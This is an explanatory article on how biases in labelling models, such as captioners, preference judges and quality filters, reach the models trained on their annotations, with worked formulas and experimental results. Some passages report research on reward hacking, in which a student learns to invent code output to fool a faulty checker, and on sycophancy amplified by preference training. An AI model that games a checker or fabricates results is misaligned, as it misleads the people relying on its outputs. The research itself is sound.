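# How labelling models pass their biases and dispositions into the models trained on their annotations

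## What labelling models do in the training of other models

Machine-learning models learn from examples, and many examples are of little use without a label, such as a description of a picture, a verdict on which of two answers is better, or a score for the quality of a web page. People once supplied most labels, but AI models now supply a large share. A labelling model is an AI model that produces captions, preferences, scores or metadata for training another model, called the student. Labelling models have their own biases; one may favour long answers, while another may overlook certain things in photographs. Whether the student acquires these biases depends on the kind of label and how the student learns from it.

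The practice is widespread. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the declared ancestry of four well-documented language models through papers, code and dataset pages. They found 350 links in which something upstream, usually another model, had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data, and 28 in which a model had inherited another's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). The 350 links include models that wrote training text as well as models that labelled data. This count is a minimum, because developers do not declare everything.

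Developers use labelling models largely because they are cheaper and faster than human annotators. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *GPIC*, built a public collection of about 101 million captioned images. The captioning took roughly 1,500 hours of computing time on H100 chips, a type of processor common in AI data centres. A person writing one caption a minute would need more than 800 working years. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, ran a small labelling model on 3,936 chips at once and annotated about 500 million web documents in three and a half hours. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, add that models give more consistent verdicts than human annotators, who tire and interpret things differently.

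That consistency also causes problems. If a thousand annotators each make their own mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out over a large dataset. A single model that slightly overrates confident prose makes the same systematic error throughout, and collecting more labels from it only repeats the error. Srivastava and Aggarwal draw this contrast by treating human error as pure noise. That overstates the difference, because people share prejudices too, but few human workforces are as uniform as one model with one prompt.

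### From raw data to labelled example

GPIC is a collection of captioned images from Flickr and Wikimedia, all under licences that permit reuse. The images were filtered before they were captioned. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model from Alibaba that handles both images and text, removed blurred, near-blank and badly exposed images, about 0.3% of the pool, and then a further 0.35% that it flagged as unsafe. A separate program removed near-duplicates.

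The same Qwen model then wrote the caption, which mentions the white porch railings, the paved path and a trash can near the bushes. It ends with a guess, based on the trees and a faint string of lights, that the photo shows "an outdoor gathering or event". Chandrasegaran and colleagues used machine captions throughout because the text that comes with web images is often missing, noisy or only loosely related to the picture. Replacing that text is called recaptioning, and the model that does it is a captioner. Recaptioning clearly adds detail, but the new caption would leave out the town or the occasion even if the photographer had named it, and the captioner's guess about the event is now part of the training data.

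The Allen Institute for AI used a labelling model to compare chat answers when it trained Olmo 3, a family of language models that it publishes along with their training data. It took prompts from sources such as WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a pool of models of varying strength answer them. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then acted as the judge, a labelling model that compares or scores another model's answers. The best answer became the "chosen" one and the worst became the "rejected" one. This record of which answer was better is a preference label, and training on such labels from a model instead of a person is AI feedback. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers deliberately kept weak models in the pool. An earlier version of the pipeline had brought no improvement, probably because nearly all the answers were good and those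 in each pair differed too little.

Quality scores can also affect the student by determining which web pages it is trained on, though it never sees the scores themselves. *CuraWeb* (2026), a method for selecting web text, uses a language model to rate documents from 0 to 3 on nine qualities, including writing, reasoning, educational value and safety. On writing, a 0 means errors so severe that the text is unreadable, and a 3 means polished prose without mistakes. Running a large model over billions of pages costs too much, so developers commonly have it score a sample, train a small classifier to reproduce those scores, and run the classifier over every page. The classifier serves as a quality filter, and pages that score below a threshold are removed. Idahl and colleagues cite the best-known example, the web corpus FineWeb-Edu, whose filter for educational value favours history and science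 and removes much writing on entertainment, business and travel.

### How a student learns from a label

A language model first learns by next-token training. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually follows more probable. A quality filter changes only the text used in this procedure. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on demonstration answers.

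A student model that describes pictures learns to produce the caption token by token, while an image generator takes the caption as input and learns to produce the picture. Both learn which words go with which sights from the captioner's output. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) recount in *i1* that most text-to-image models have trained on machine-written captions since early examples such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3 showed the benefit. They captioned their own 168 million images with one model and one instruction, which was to describe the image in detail in a paragraph. In smaller trials, they compared five captioners on the same pictures and found that the choice of captioner substantially affected the student's performance.

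The length of the captions also mattered. On GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts, a student trained only on long captions scored 0.17, while one trained only on short captions scored 0.47. Expanding the prompts into paragraphs raised the scores to 0.73 for the long-caption student and 0.60 for the short-caption student. The developers had asked the captioner for these lengths, but a student could pick up a habit nobody asked for in the same way.

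The student can't copy a ranking as it would a written answer, so preference labels need other methods. The older approach trains a reward model to score answers, adjusting it until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The student then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any preferences in the labels therefore reach the student only through the reward model.

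Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the student directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. The student therefore learns from the difference between the two answers. If the chosen answers are on average both more accurate and more flattering, DPO cannot determine which quality the judge was rewarding.

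In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the student writes several answers to each prompt instead of learning from fixed pairs. A judge or a checking program scores each answer, and training favours those that score above the group's average. For open-ended chat in Olmo 3's training, the judge was Qwen3 32B, which gave each answer a score between 0 and 1 without a reference answer for comparison. Because only an answer's score relative to the group matters, a judge's mild preference can determine which answers training favours when they are otherwise equally good. The original form of GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which enlarges small differences, but Olmo 3's training left that step out.

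A student trained hard enough against a reward model may find bad answers that score well, including near-gibberish that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which grows as the student's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. DPO's comparison with the frozen copy does a similar job. The penalty also limits how much of a judge's preferences the student can absorb. Yet *Olmo 3* describes removing it from reinforcement learning as common practice, and reports that doing so caused neither instability nor over-optimization. This doesn't show whether the student took on the judge's preferences, which could happen even in a stable run.

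### Labelling and distillation

Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher's own answers, whereas a labelling model describes or judges material from somewhere else. When GPT-4.1 ranks answers that other models wrote, the resulting preference pairs contain its choices but none of its text. If the student later resembles GPT-4.1, the resemblance came through those choices. A shared habit is therefore harder to explain than it would be in distillation, where the student could have copied it directly.

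Labelling and distillation overlap. A caption is a label for a photograph, but it is also text the captioning model wrote, so a student that learns to write such captions is distilling that model in the ordinary sense. The small classifiers used in quality filters are distilled from larger scoring models before they label anything.

The other half of Olmo 3's preference data is harder to classify. No judge compared the answers in those pairs. The developers took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer is generally better. They call this delta learning. The student trains on a teacher's text, as in distillation, but it learns from the contrast with a weaker model's text. Training Olmo 3's reasoning model to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's output made its performance worse, while training it to prefer that output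 over the small model's improved it.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined what else models learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. They asked models factual questions, pushed back on correct answers, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave 35%. The labels in those pairs marked Qwen3 32B's answers as better than Qwen3 0.6B's, and the larger model gives in to pushback far more often. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were the chosen ones, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

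The answers were the same in both runs, so the direction of the labels must account for the difference. Imitating the chosen answers without the rejected ones produced less than half of DPO's increase, as did DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone, where the answers came from many models. In this case, the trait belonged to the models that wrote the answers, and the ranking determined which way the student moved. Because there was no judge, the trait can't be called a judge's bias.

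### Three claims that need separate evidence

To infer that a student model is biased because its labelling model is biased, one has to make three claims, and each can be false while the other two are true.

The claim that a labelling model passed a bias to a student model has three parts. The first is that the labeller is biased, which researchers can test directly, for instance by giving it two answers that differ only in length. The second is that the bias appears in the labels. This requires checking the dataset, because the labeller may rarely judge cases where the bias matters, or the developers may filter out the affected labels. The third is that the biased labels changed the student. Testing this requires comparing students whose labels differ but whose training is otherwise as similar as possible, as in the label swap by Blank and colleagues. Comparing a student before and after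 training gives weaker evidence, because training changes many things at once. The term "transfer" is best kept for a measured change in the student that a trait of the labelling model caused.

Length bias in Olmo 3 is a nearly complete example of a judge's bias passing into the models trained on its annotations. The developers note that language-model judges, including their own, tend to prefer longer answers. In the GPT-judged data before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs. Models trained on such data wrote much longer answers, and when the developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs, the models' answers became substantially shorter. The judge was not the only source of the skew, however. The delta-learning pairs, which had no judge, showed a slightly larger one (564 tokens on the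 same measure) because larger models write longer answers.

Brand preferences are a more puzzling case because they shifted even though the preference data hardly mentions brands. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examines Tulu 3, an earlier Allen Institute model whose preference labels all came from GPT-4o. At each stage of its training, Tulu chose between a brand GPT-4o recommended and a different one Tulu's base model favoured. DPO shifted its choices toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14). In Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs, the chosen answers named the picked brand three times and the rejected answers once, and Tulu 3's data is about as sparse.

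There is some evidence that the judge has a preference and that the student shifted toward it, but the search found almost nothing in the data to connect the two. Indirect associations in the data might explain the shift, and the search could not rule them out. The evidence linking the shift to this particular judge is also weak. The researchers queried a later release of GPT-4o than the one that labelled Tulu's data, and a student that had merely lost its old preference would tend to look, on this test, as though it had moved toward the judge's.

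## How a systematic labelling error changes the trained model

A labelling error can disappear during training, persist at its original size, or grow. The outcome depends on whether the error is random or systematic, and on how the labels are used to train the student model. The student may learn to reproduce the labels, learn from the rankings they record, or train on documents selected by score.

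Suppose a judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge also scores every answer with bullet points 0.2 too high. Over 10,000 such answers, the random errors shift the average score by about 0.01 (1 divided by the square root of 10,000), but the 0.2 remains. With a million answers, the random part would shrink to 0.001, and a model trained on these scores would learn the inflated scores more precisely.

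*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same argument about human raters who work under strain. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose condition shifts a preference by δ, the pooled preference shifts by fδ, however many raters there are. Raters who resemble one another also supply less information than the same number of independent raters. In a hypothetical workforce of 1,000, split into groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. A single labelling model is the extreme case, since every label comes from the same rater.

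### Imitation

With enough data and capacity, a student trained to imitate labels until its loss stops falling reproduces the labeller's probabilities, including its mistakes. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the labeller gives label y to input x, and p(y|x) the student's probability for the same label. The average training loss is the entropy of q, which the student can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, which is zero only when p and q are identical.

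Random labelling mistakes do limited harm. If a labeller answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and errs at random, the student model learns to assign 80% probability to the right answer to each question, so it is right every time when it gives its most probable answer. If another labeller is also 80% accurate but always wrong about the longest fifth of the questions, a student that copies it will be wrong about them too.

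In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI compared systematic and random labelling errors. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features, using science questions. In one version, the labeller used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy it perfectly and ended up hardly more accurate. In the other, they flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched the labeller's, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

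An omission by the captioner has a different effect on an image generator. If the captions never state some attribute a, the generator learns

p(image | caption) = Σₐ p(a | caption) · p(image | a, caption).

When captions omit an attribute, an image model trained on them reproduces that attribute in the proportions found in the training images. Suppose 70% of the street photographs in a collection show daylight and the captioner never mentions the light. A request for a street with parked cars will produce daylight about 70% of the time. Adding "at night" to the request may not change that, because no caption connected those words with dark pictures.

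The omission leaves the proportion of night images in the generator's output as it was in the photographs, but it reduces the user's control over that proportion. Users rarely lose all control in practice, because captions may mention lit windows or headlights, which go with darkness, and generators often process prompts with a text model that learned about night from other data.

### Ranking

A ranking error can grow during training, because training on preferences pushes the model towards whatever scores higher instead of matching how often the judge chose it. The judge's reward for an answer can be written as the answer's true quality, plus a bias b if it has some favoured feature, such as bullet points. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability of choosing one answer over another is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) and d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. If two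 answers are equally good and only one has the feature, a bias of b = 0.2 means that the judge picks the one with the feature 55% of the time, which an auditor could easily dismiss as too small to matter.

The student then trains to maximize its average reward minus the KL penalty, which is β times its divergence from the reference model it started as. Call the reference model's probabilities p₀. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, derives the best possible policy (the student's probabilities over answers):

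p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by rewriting the quantity being maximized as β log Z minus β times the student's divergence from this policy. The first term is fixed, so the student does best when the divergence is zero. DPO aims at the same optimum.

The labelling error multiplies the weight of every answer with the feature by exp(b/β). If answers with and without the feature are otherwise equally good, the odds of the feature are multiplied by the same amount. With b = 0.2, which is a lean of 5 percentage points in the judge's preferences, and β = 0.1, the factor is e², or about 7.4. A feature found in 20% of the reference model's answers has odds of 0.25, which rise to 1.85, so it appears in about 65% of the student's answers.

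| Penalty strength β | Feature's share if it starts at 20% | Feature's share if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 36% |

These figures apply when the reward model fits the judge's preferences exactly, training reaches the optimum, and the feature does not affect quality. If bullet points made answers worse by 0.2, the bias would only cancel the loss, and the share of answers with bullet points would stay at 20%. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and real training stops short of the optimum, so the table is a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

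Papers define β in opposite ways, so readers comparing them need to check which convention each one uses. Here, a large β keeps the student close to its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the factor as exp(βr) and the penalty as 1/β, so a large β means harder optimization. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) use the same convention as Shapira et al.

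Shapira and colleagues study human raters who favour answers that agree with the user's mistakes, but their algebra applies to any judge. They show that if a share p of the student's answers initially have some feature, training changes that share by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the student almost always or almost never shows the feature. The share rises if answers with the feature have a higher average exp(r/β) than answers without it. Under weak optimization, this reduces to comparing average rewards. Under strong optimization, a few answers with extreme rewards can dominate the average and reverse the direction of the change, so a bias measured on typical answers may not predict which way the share moves.

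They also show that the reward model can learn to favour the feature only from pairs in which one answer has it and the other lacks it. The effect depends on the average log-odds of the judge's choices in those pairs, not just on how often it chooses the answer with the feature, so a few strong preferences against the feature can outweigh many slight preferences for it.

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct test, because experimenters can introduce an error into the reward and observe its effect on the student model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on arithmetic, using GRPO-style methods and a checker whose mistakes they controlled. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. A rule that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned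 to avoid that format.

Wrongly accepting answers did more damage than wrongly rejecting them. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below its normal final value. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero, because the student learned to write code and then invent its output. The result depended largely on how common the rewarded pattern was at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Rare patterns that tended to appear in wrong answers mostly disappeared.

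The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the student turned out. In another run, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on both sides of the correct number, and then on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse student, apparently because it pushed the student's estimates steadily in one direction. These were planted errors on simple sums, and a judge's preferences in open-ended chat are more complicated. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of an error's pattern, which comparing finished models can't do.

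The tolerance for random error has limits too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and explains the usual result with one quantity, J, which is 1 minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections. Random errors multiply the difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers by J. Flipping 40% of rewards leaves J = 0.2, so right answers still have a higher expected reward, but the difference is only a fifth of its original size. One model in the review reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of its questions were flipped, against 76% with clean rewards. Another collapsed at 30%, which J alone would not predict.

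### Selection

Random scoring errors in a quality filter admit some poor documents and reject some good ones, but they do so equally across subjects and styles, so the mix of documents stays roughly the same. A systematic error shifts the mix, and making the filter stricter increases the shift.

Suppose a labeller scores equal numbers of essays and forum posts of equal quality, but scores the forum posts 0.3 standard deviations too low. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a threshold that keeps the top 10% of essays lies 1.28 standard deviations above the essays' average and 1.58 above the forum posts' average. Only 5.7% of the forum posts pass, so the documents that remain are 64% essays and 36% forum posts.

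If the threshold keeps only 1% of essays, 0.43% of forum posts pass, and the mix becomes about 70% essays and 30% forum posts. A lenient filter that keeps half the essays would give 57% essays and 43% forum posts. The average error is 0.3 in every case, but the proportional gap between the two score distributions widens toward the high end, which is the only part a strict filter keeps. A developer who tightens a filter to raise quality therefore also increases the labeller's influence over subject and style.

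The bias exists only in the proportions of different kinds of documents, so it can't be seen in any single document. This calculation, unlike the ranking result, doesn't depend on training reaching an optimum, because the shift is complete before training begins.

The same logic applies when a developer generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. A larger N works like a stricter threshold. Shapira and colleagues tested this with prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Raising N made the selected answer agree with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

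### When the student corrects its labeller

Student models often perform better than a perfect copy of their labeller would. Burns and colleagues trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. They measured the share of the performance gap the student recovered, where 0 means it did no better than its labeller and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. Larger students also copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

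The likely reason is that a large pretrained model already represents much of what the task requires, so the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for simple models that a student can learn the easy features from its teacher and rely on its own broader pretraining for the hard ones. They also show that stronger regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, can let a student avoid reproducing its teacher's errors.

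*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes more exactly which labelling errors a student inherits. Under squared error, a linear student inherits the part of the labeller's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. The paper gives two cases in which the labellers have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, so the labellers' average error alone doesn't determine whether the student will be more or less accurate than they are.

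This explains why a student that resembles its labeller is poorly placed to correct the labeller's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has learned things the other hasn't. Burns and colleagues created the opposite condition by adding the labeller's verdict to every prompt, which made imitation trivial. The share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

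Correction was also weak when the students learned to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, recovering only about 10% of the gap. This result is more relevant to a judge's tastes than most weak-to-strong experiments, which involve questions with correct answers. Pretraining may teach a student enough chemistry to overcome a wrong chemistry label, but it contains little that contradicts a judge's preference for long answers.

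Research on distillation, where the student is usually smaller than its teacher, provides further evidence that students can't be relied on to correct their teachers' errors. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found in *Teacher's pet* that image classifiers inherited and amplified their teachers' errors on classes with few examples, even as overall accuracy rose. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) describes a student that classified faces by gender about equally well across racial groups when trained without a teacher. After it imitated a teacher that was more accurate on average but did poorly on one group, its accuracy improved overall, but less for that group.

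A single training setting can affect how fair the student model is. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi (2024) varied the temperature, which controls how much the teacher's probabilities are evened out before the student learns to match them. Higher temperatures made students fairer on two standard measures, and at the highest some were fairer than their teachers. This may be because the evened-out probabilities convey the teacher's uncertainty as well as its top prediction.

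Balancing the data does not always help. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied labellers that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as identifying water birds by the water behind them. When a student model trained on their labels saw pictures with the same skew as the labeller's own training data, it beat the labeller on all four image collections. Its advantage shrank as its pictures became more balanced. Balanced data contains more of the unusual pictures that the labeller gets wrong, so it probably also contains more wrong labels. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

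Stopping early can help, because students tend to learn the general pattern before the labeller's particular mistakes. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students much larger than their labellers often improved and then got worse within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. In preference training, stopping early keeps the student closer to its starting point, much as a larger β does, so the student absorbs less of the bias but also learns less about quality.

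Random noise in the labels has a similar drawback. If a fifth of the preference labels in the earlier example were flipped at random, the judge's 55% would become 53%, and the feature would rise to about 45% of answers instead of 65%. The noise also makes real differences in quality look smaller, and large differences shrink proportionally more than small ones. Lowering β to compensate brings the bias back.

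Mixing labellers reduces only the errors they don't share. If three judges' rewards are averaged and only one judge has the bias of 0.2, the average bias is 0.067 and the feature rises to 33%. If all three have it, averaging changes nothing. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. Li and Cai show that comparing labellers reveals only how their errors differ, because any error common to all of them cancels when one label is subtracted from another. Detecting a shared error requires some correct labels from another source, or reliable knowledge of how the labellers were trained.

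## Image captions and the blind spots of the captioner

An image generator learns to connect words with images from the captions on its training pictures. If a captioner never names a certain flower, or often names the wrong one, the generator is unlikely to learn to draw that flower on request. Most developers accept this risk because machine-written captions make generators much better at following prompts in general. OpenAI's account of the training data for DALL-E 3, the image generator it released in 2023, contains evidence of both the risk and the benefit.

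### Recaptioning step by step

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues built their captioner from a language model that also received a compressed version of each image. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, produced the compressed version. After training on web images and their accompanying text, the captioner had learned the patterns of that text, including a tendency to leave out details.

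The researchers then trained two versions of the captioner further, each on a different small set of captions. The first set mentioned only the main subject of each picture. The second had long captions that also covered the background, colours, style and any visible text. Each version wrote a new caption for every image in the training data, so these two small sets largely determined what millions of captions would mention.

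One picture came with the text "23 (19 of 30) 1200", which is useless for training. The short caption called it "a jar of rhubarb liqueur", while the long one described rhubarb pieces "waiting to be pickled", so at least one is wrong. The long captions also contain opinions, such as that a bathroom is "luxurious" and that the tub against its wooden wall creates "a serene and relaxing ambiance".

In the last step, the image model trained on a mix of original text and machine captions, with one or the other chosen at random each time a picture came up. Betker and colleagues trained three otherwise identical models, one on original text alone, one on 95% short machine captions, and one on 95% long machine captions. They compared the models by CLIP score, which is CLIP's measure of the similarity between a generated picture and a caption. Both models trained on machine captions scored slightly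 higher than the model trained on original text alone when the test used original captions, and much higher when it used long machine captions.

One study concluded that machine captions had no downside. Its CLIP scores are a weak test of that, because the captioner also relied on a CLIP-style summary of each picture. The captions could omit a detail missing from those summaries without lowering the scores.

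"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" also compares models trained with different shares of long machine captions. The model trained with 65% fell so far behind that it was dropped midway. Among the models trained with 80%, 90% and 95%, a higher share always gave better results. DALL-E 3 was trained on 95% machine captions and 5% original text.

Betker and colleagues kept the original text for 5% of their training captions to guard against the captioner's habits. They noted that an image model whose training captions all begin with a space will work badly on prompts that don't. A captioner might have many such habits, including its use of capital letters, its punctuation or a tendency to start with "a" or "an". They warned that these are hard to detect and "will become biases of our text-to-image model". People write less uniformly, so mixing in their captions should weaken these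 habits, although no experiment tested whether 5% was enough.

The paper's section on limitations describes two of the captioner's faults that did reach the image model. The captioner was unreliable about where things were, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind". The captioner also often invented the genus and species of a plant in a botanical drawing, even when the correct name was printed in the picture. With birds, it either invented the species or left it out. DALL-E 3 was also poor at drawing particular species, and one published example is its failed attempt at *Arum dioscoridis*, a Mediterranean plant.

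The captioner's strengths seem to have carried over too. The developers took care to have it transcribe prominent words in pictures, and they credit this for DALL-E 3's ability to draw text. In all these cases, the link between captioner and generator is the developers' own diagnosis. A proper test would require training a second generator on captions from a captioner that was better at describing placement or identifying species, and they didn't do this.

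The technical report on Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), gives a different reason for keeping original captions. Its developers worried that the image model might forget concepts that their captioner, CogVLM, hadn't learned. They therefore used half original and half machine captions, a much smaller share of machine captions than OpenAI used.

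The share of original text in the training captions matters most for rare names. Suppose a village's name appears in the original text of 20 pictures, the captioner never writes it, and the image model is trained on each picture once. If each picture has a 5% chance of keeping its original text, the name would appear in training once on average, with a 36% chance of never appearing (0.95 to the power of 20). With a 50% chance, it would appear about ten times.

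To test their mix of captions, the Stable Diffusion 3 developers trained one model on original captions and another on the mix. The mix raised the overall score on GenEval, the benchmark of short prompts, from 43% to 50%. Success at placing objects rose from 6.5% to 18%, and at giving each of two objects its own colour from 12% to 25%. Scores for single objects and simple colours fell slightly. The placement result suggests that a captioner like DALL-E 3's can be bad at describing positions and still improve on web text that hardly mentions them.

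The test could not show whether the original half preserved rare concepts, because it included no model trained entirely on machine captions and because GenEval tests ordinary objects, which any captioner can name.

### Inherited style

The best-controlled evidence that a captioner's writing shapes the image model comes from the i1 experiments of June 2026. Zeng and colleagues used one captioner and one set of pictures, ImageNet-22K, and changed only the instruction, asking for either a detailed paragraph or one short sentence. They then trained image models on six mixtures of the long and short captions. A model trained only on long captions did badly on GenEval's short prompts.

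| Long captions in training | Short prompts as written | Short prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts expanded into paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

In the table, repeating the same short prompt 12 times raised the score of the model trained on long captions from 0.17 to 0.49, although the repetition added no information about the picture. The model could already draw most of what it failed to draw from the short prompts, but its training had made it depend on long ones.

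Making 20% of the training captions short raised the score on short prompts from 0.17 to 0.26 and left the score on expanded prompts at 0.73. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless trained their final model on long captions alone and used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to expand users' prompts.

OpenAI had used the same remedy for DALL-E 3, with GPT-4 turning short prompts into long descriptions. For the prompt "A bird scaring a scarecrow", GPT-4 added a sunlit field, tattered clothing and a bird with an impressive wingspan. Developers thus put another model between the user and the picture to compensate for a habit inherited from the captioner, and that model now fills in the details the user left open.

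Recent generators also tend to produce a narrow range of pictures from short prompts. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) tested them as sources of training images and found that a class name alone, such as an animal's name, often produced pictures that were too similar. Detailed captions taken from real photographs widened the range considerably. Training on long captions would explain this, but the study compared finished models and did not vary their training captions.

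The i1 comparison of five captioners, mentioned earlier, is harder to interpret. All five were Qwen models, ranging from the older Qwen2-VL 2B to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The models whose captions worked better also tended to write longer ones, so their advantage could have come from accuracy, detail or merely length.

A caption can be long without being detailed. *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) scored captions by how much of the picture they covered and how specifically they described each object. Training on the highest-scoring captions, at most 20% of the collection, gave better results than training on the full collection or on captions selected by length. Selecting from the i1 captions in a similar way might separate the captioners' accuracy from their wordiness.

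Asking one captioner for several captions does not remove its habits either. The wording varies, but if the captioner doesn't recognize a bird, probably none of its captions will identify it. Zeng and colleagues tried five captions per picture and saw modest gains on two of three benchmarks. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) likewise reports a slight benefit from choosing at random among a captioner's five most confident captions instead of always using the top one.

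In the caption-length experiment, the student acquired a trait that the developers had asked for. *I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022), an older study, found a trait that nobody had requested. The study used Curie, an OpenAI language model, to invent captions without seeing any pictures, based on examples from COCO, a collection of photographs with human captions. A captioning model trained on Curie's text then overused words such as "pictured", "lays" and "cityscape", which almost never occur in COCO. The effect was weaker with captions from another language model, GPT-J, so the habit probably came from Curie and not from the task. The student here writes captions, so this is also distillation in the sense used earlier.

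These results are clear evidence that models inherit the captioner's style, but they provide little evidence about whether models also inherit its values. This is partly because GenEval checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. A model could absorb the captioner's opinions about which homes are luxurious or which people look professional and still get the same score.

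Such opinions are also harder to find because of how an image generator uses captions. Every caption has a length, so the effect of length shows up on every prompt. If a captioner calls only certain bathrooms luxurious, the generator learns to associate the word with those bathrooms, and the opinion appears only when a user asks for luxury. To test for this, researchers would need two captioners known to apply an evaluative word differently, the same pictures captioned by both, and prompts that use the word. The i1 experiments used the same pictures but had neither such captioners nor such prompts. The next section covers a related problem with captions that assign gender or race to the people in a picture.

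### Omission and invention

A captioner can omit something in the picture or describe something that isn't there. Omissions mainly reduce the user's control over an image generator trained on the captions, as the earlier example of night-time streets showed. Invented objects weaken the link the generator learns between a word and the thing it names. If 17% of the captions that mention a scarf belong to pictures without one, a generator that matched its training data perfectly would leave out the scarf in 17% of the pictures where the user asked for it. Real generators have a different rate because their sampling methods usually exaggerate the influence of the prompt.

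Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, compared the two errors directly. In their terms, a caption has high precision if what it states is true, and high recall if it covers most of the picture. They took about 8,000 images with human-written captions, some for the whole picture and some for regions within it. They lowered recall by leaving out the regional captions, and lowered precision by replacing some sentences with versions a language model had altered, most of which were still largely correct. They then fine-tuned an image generator on each combination and tested whether it gave objects the right colours, shapes, textures and positions.

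| Sentences left unaltered | Score with the overall caption only | Score with three regional captions added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| 75% | 0.299 | 0.336 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.347 |

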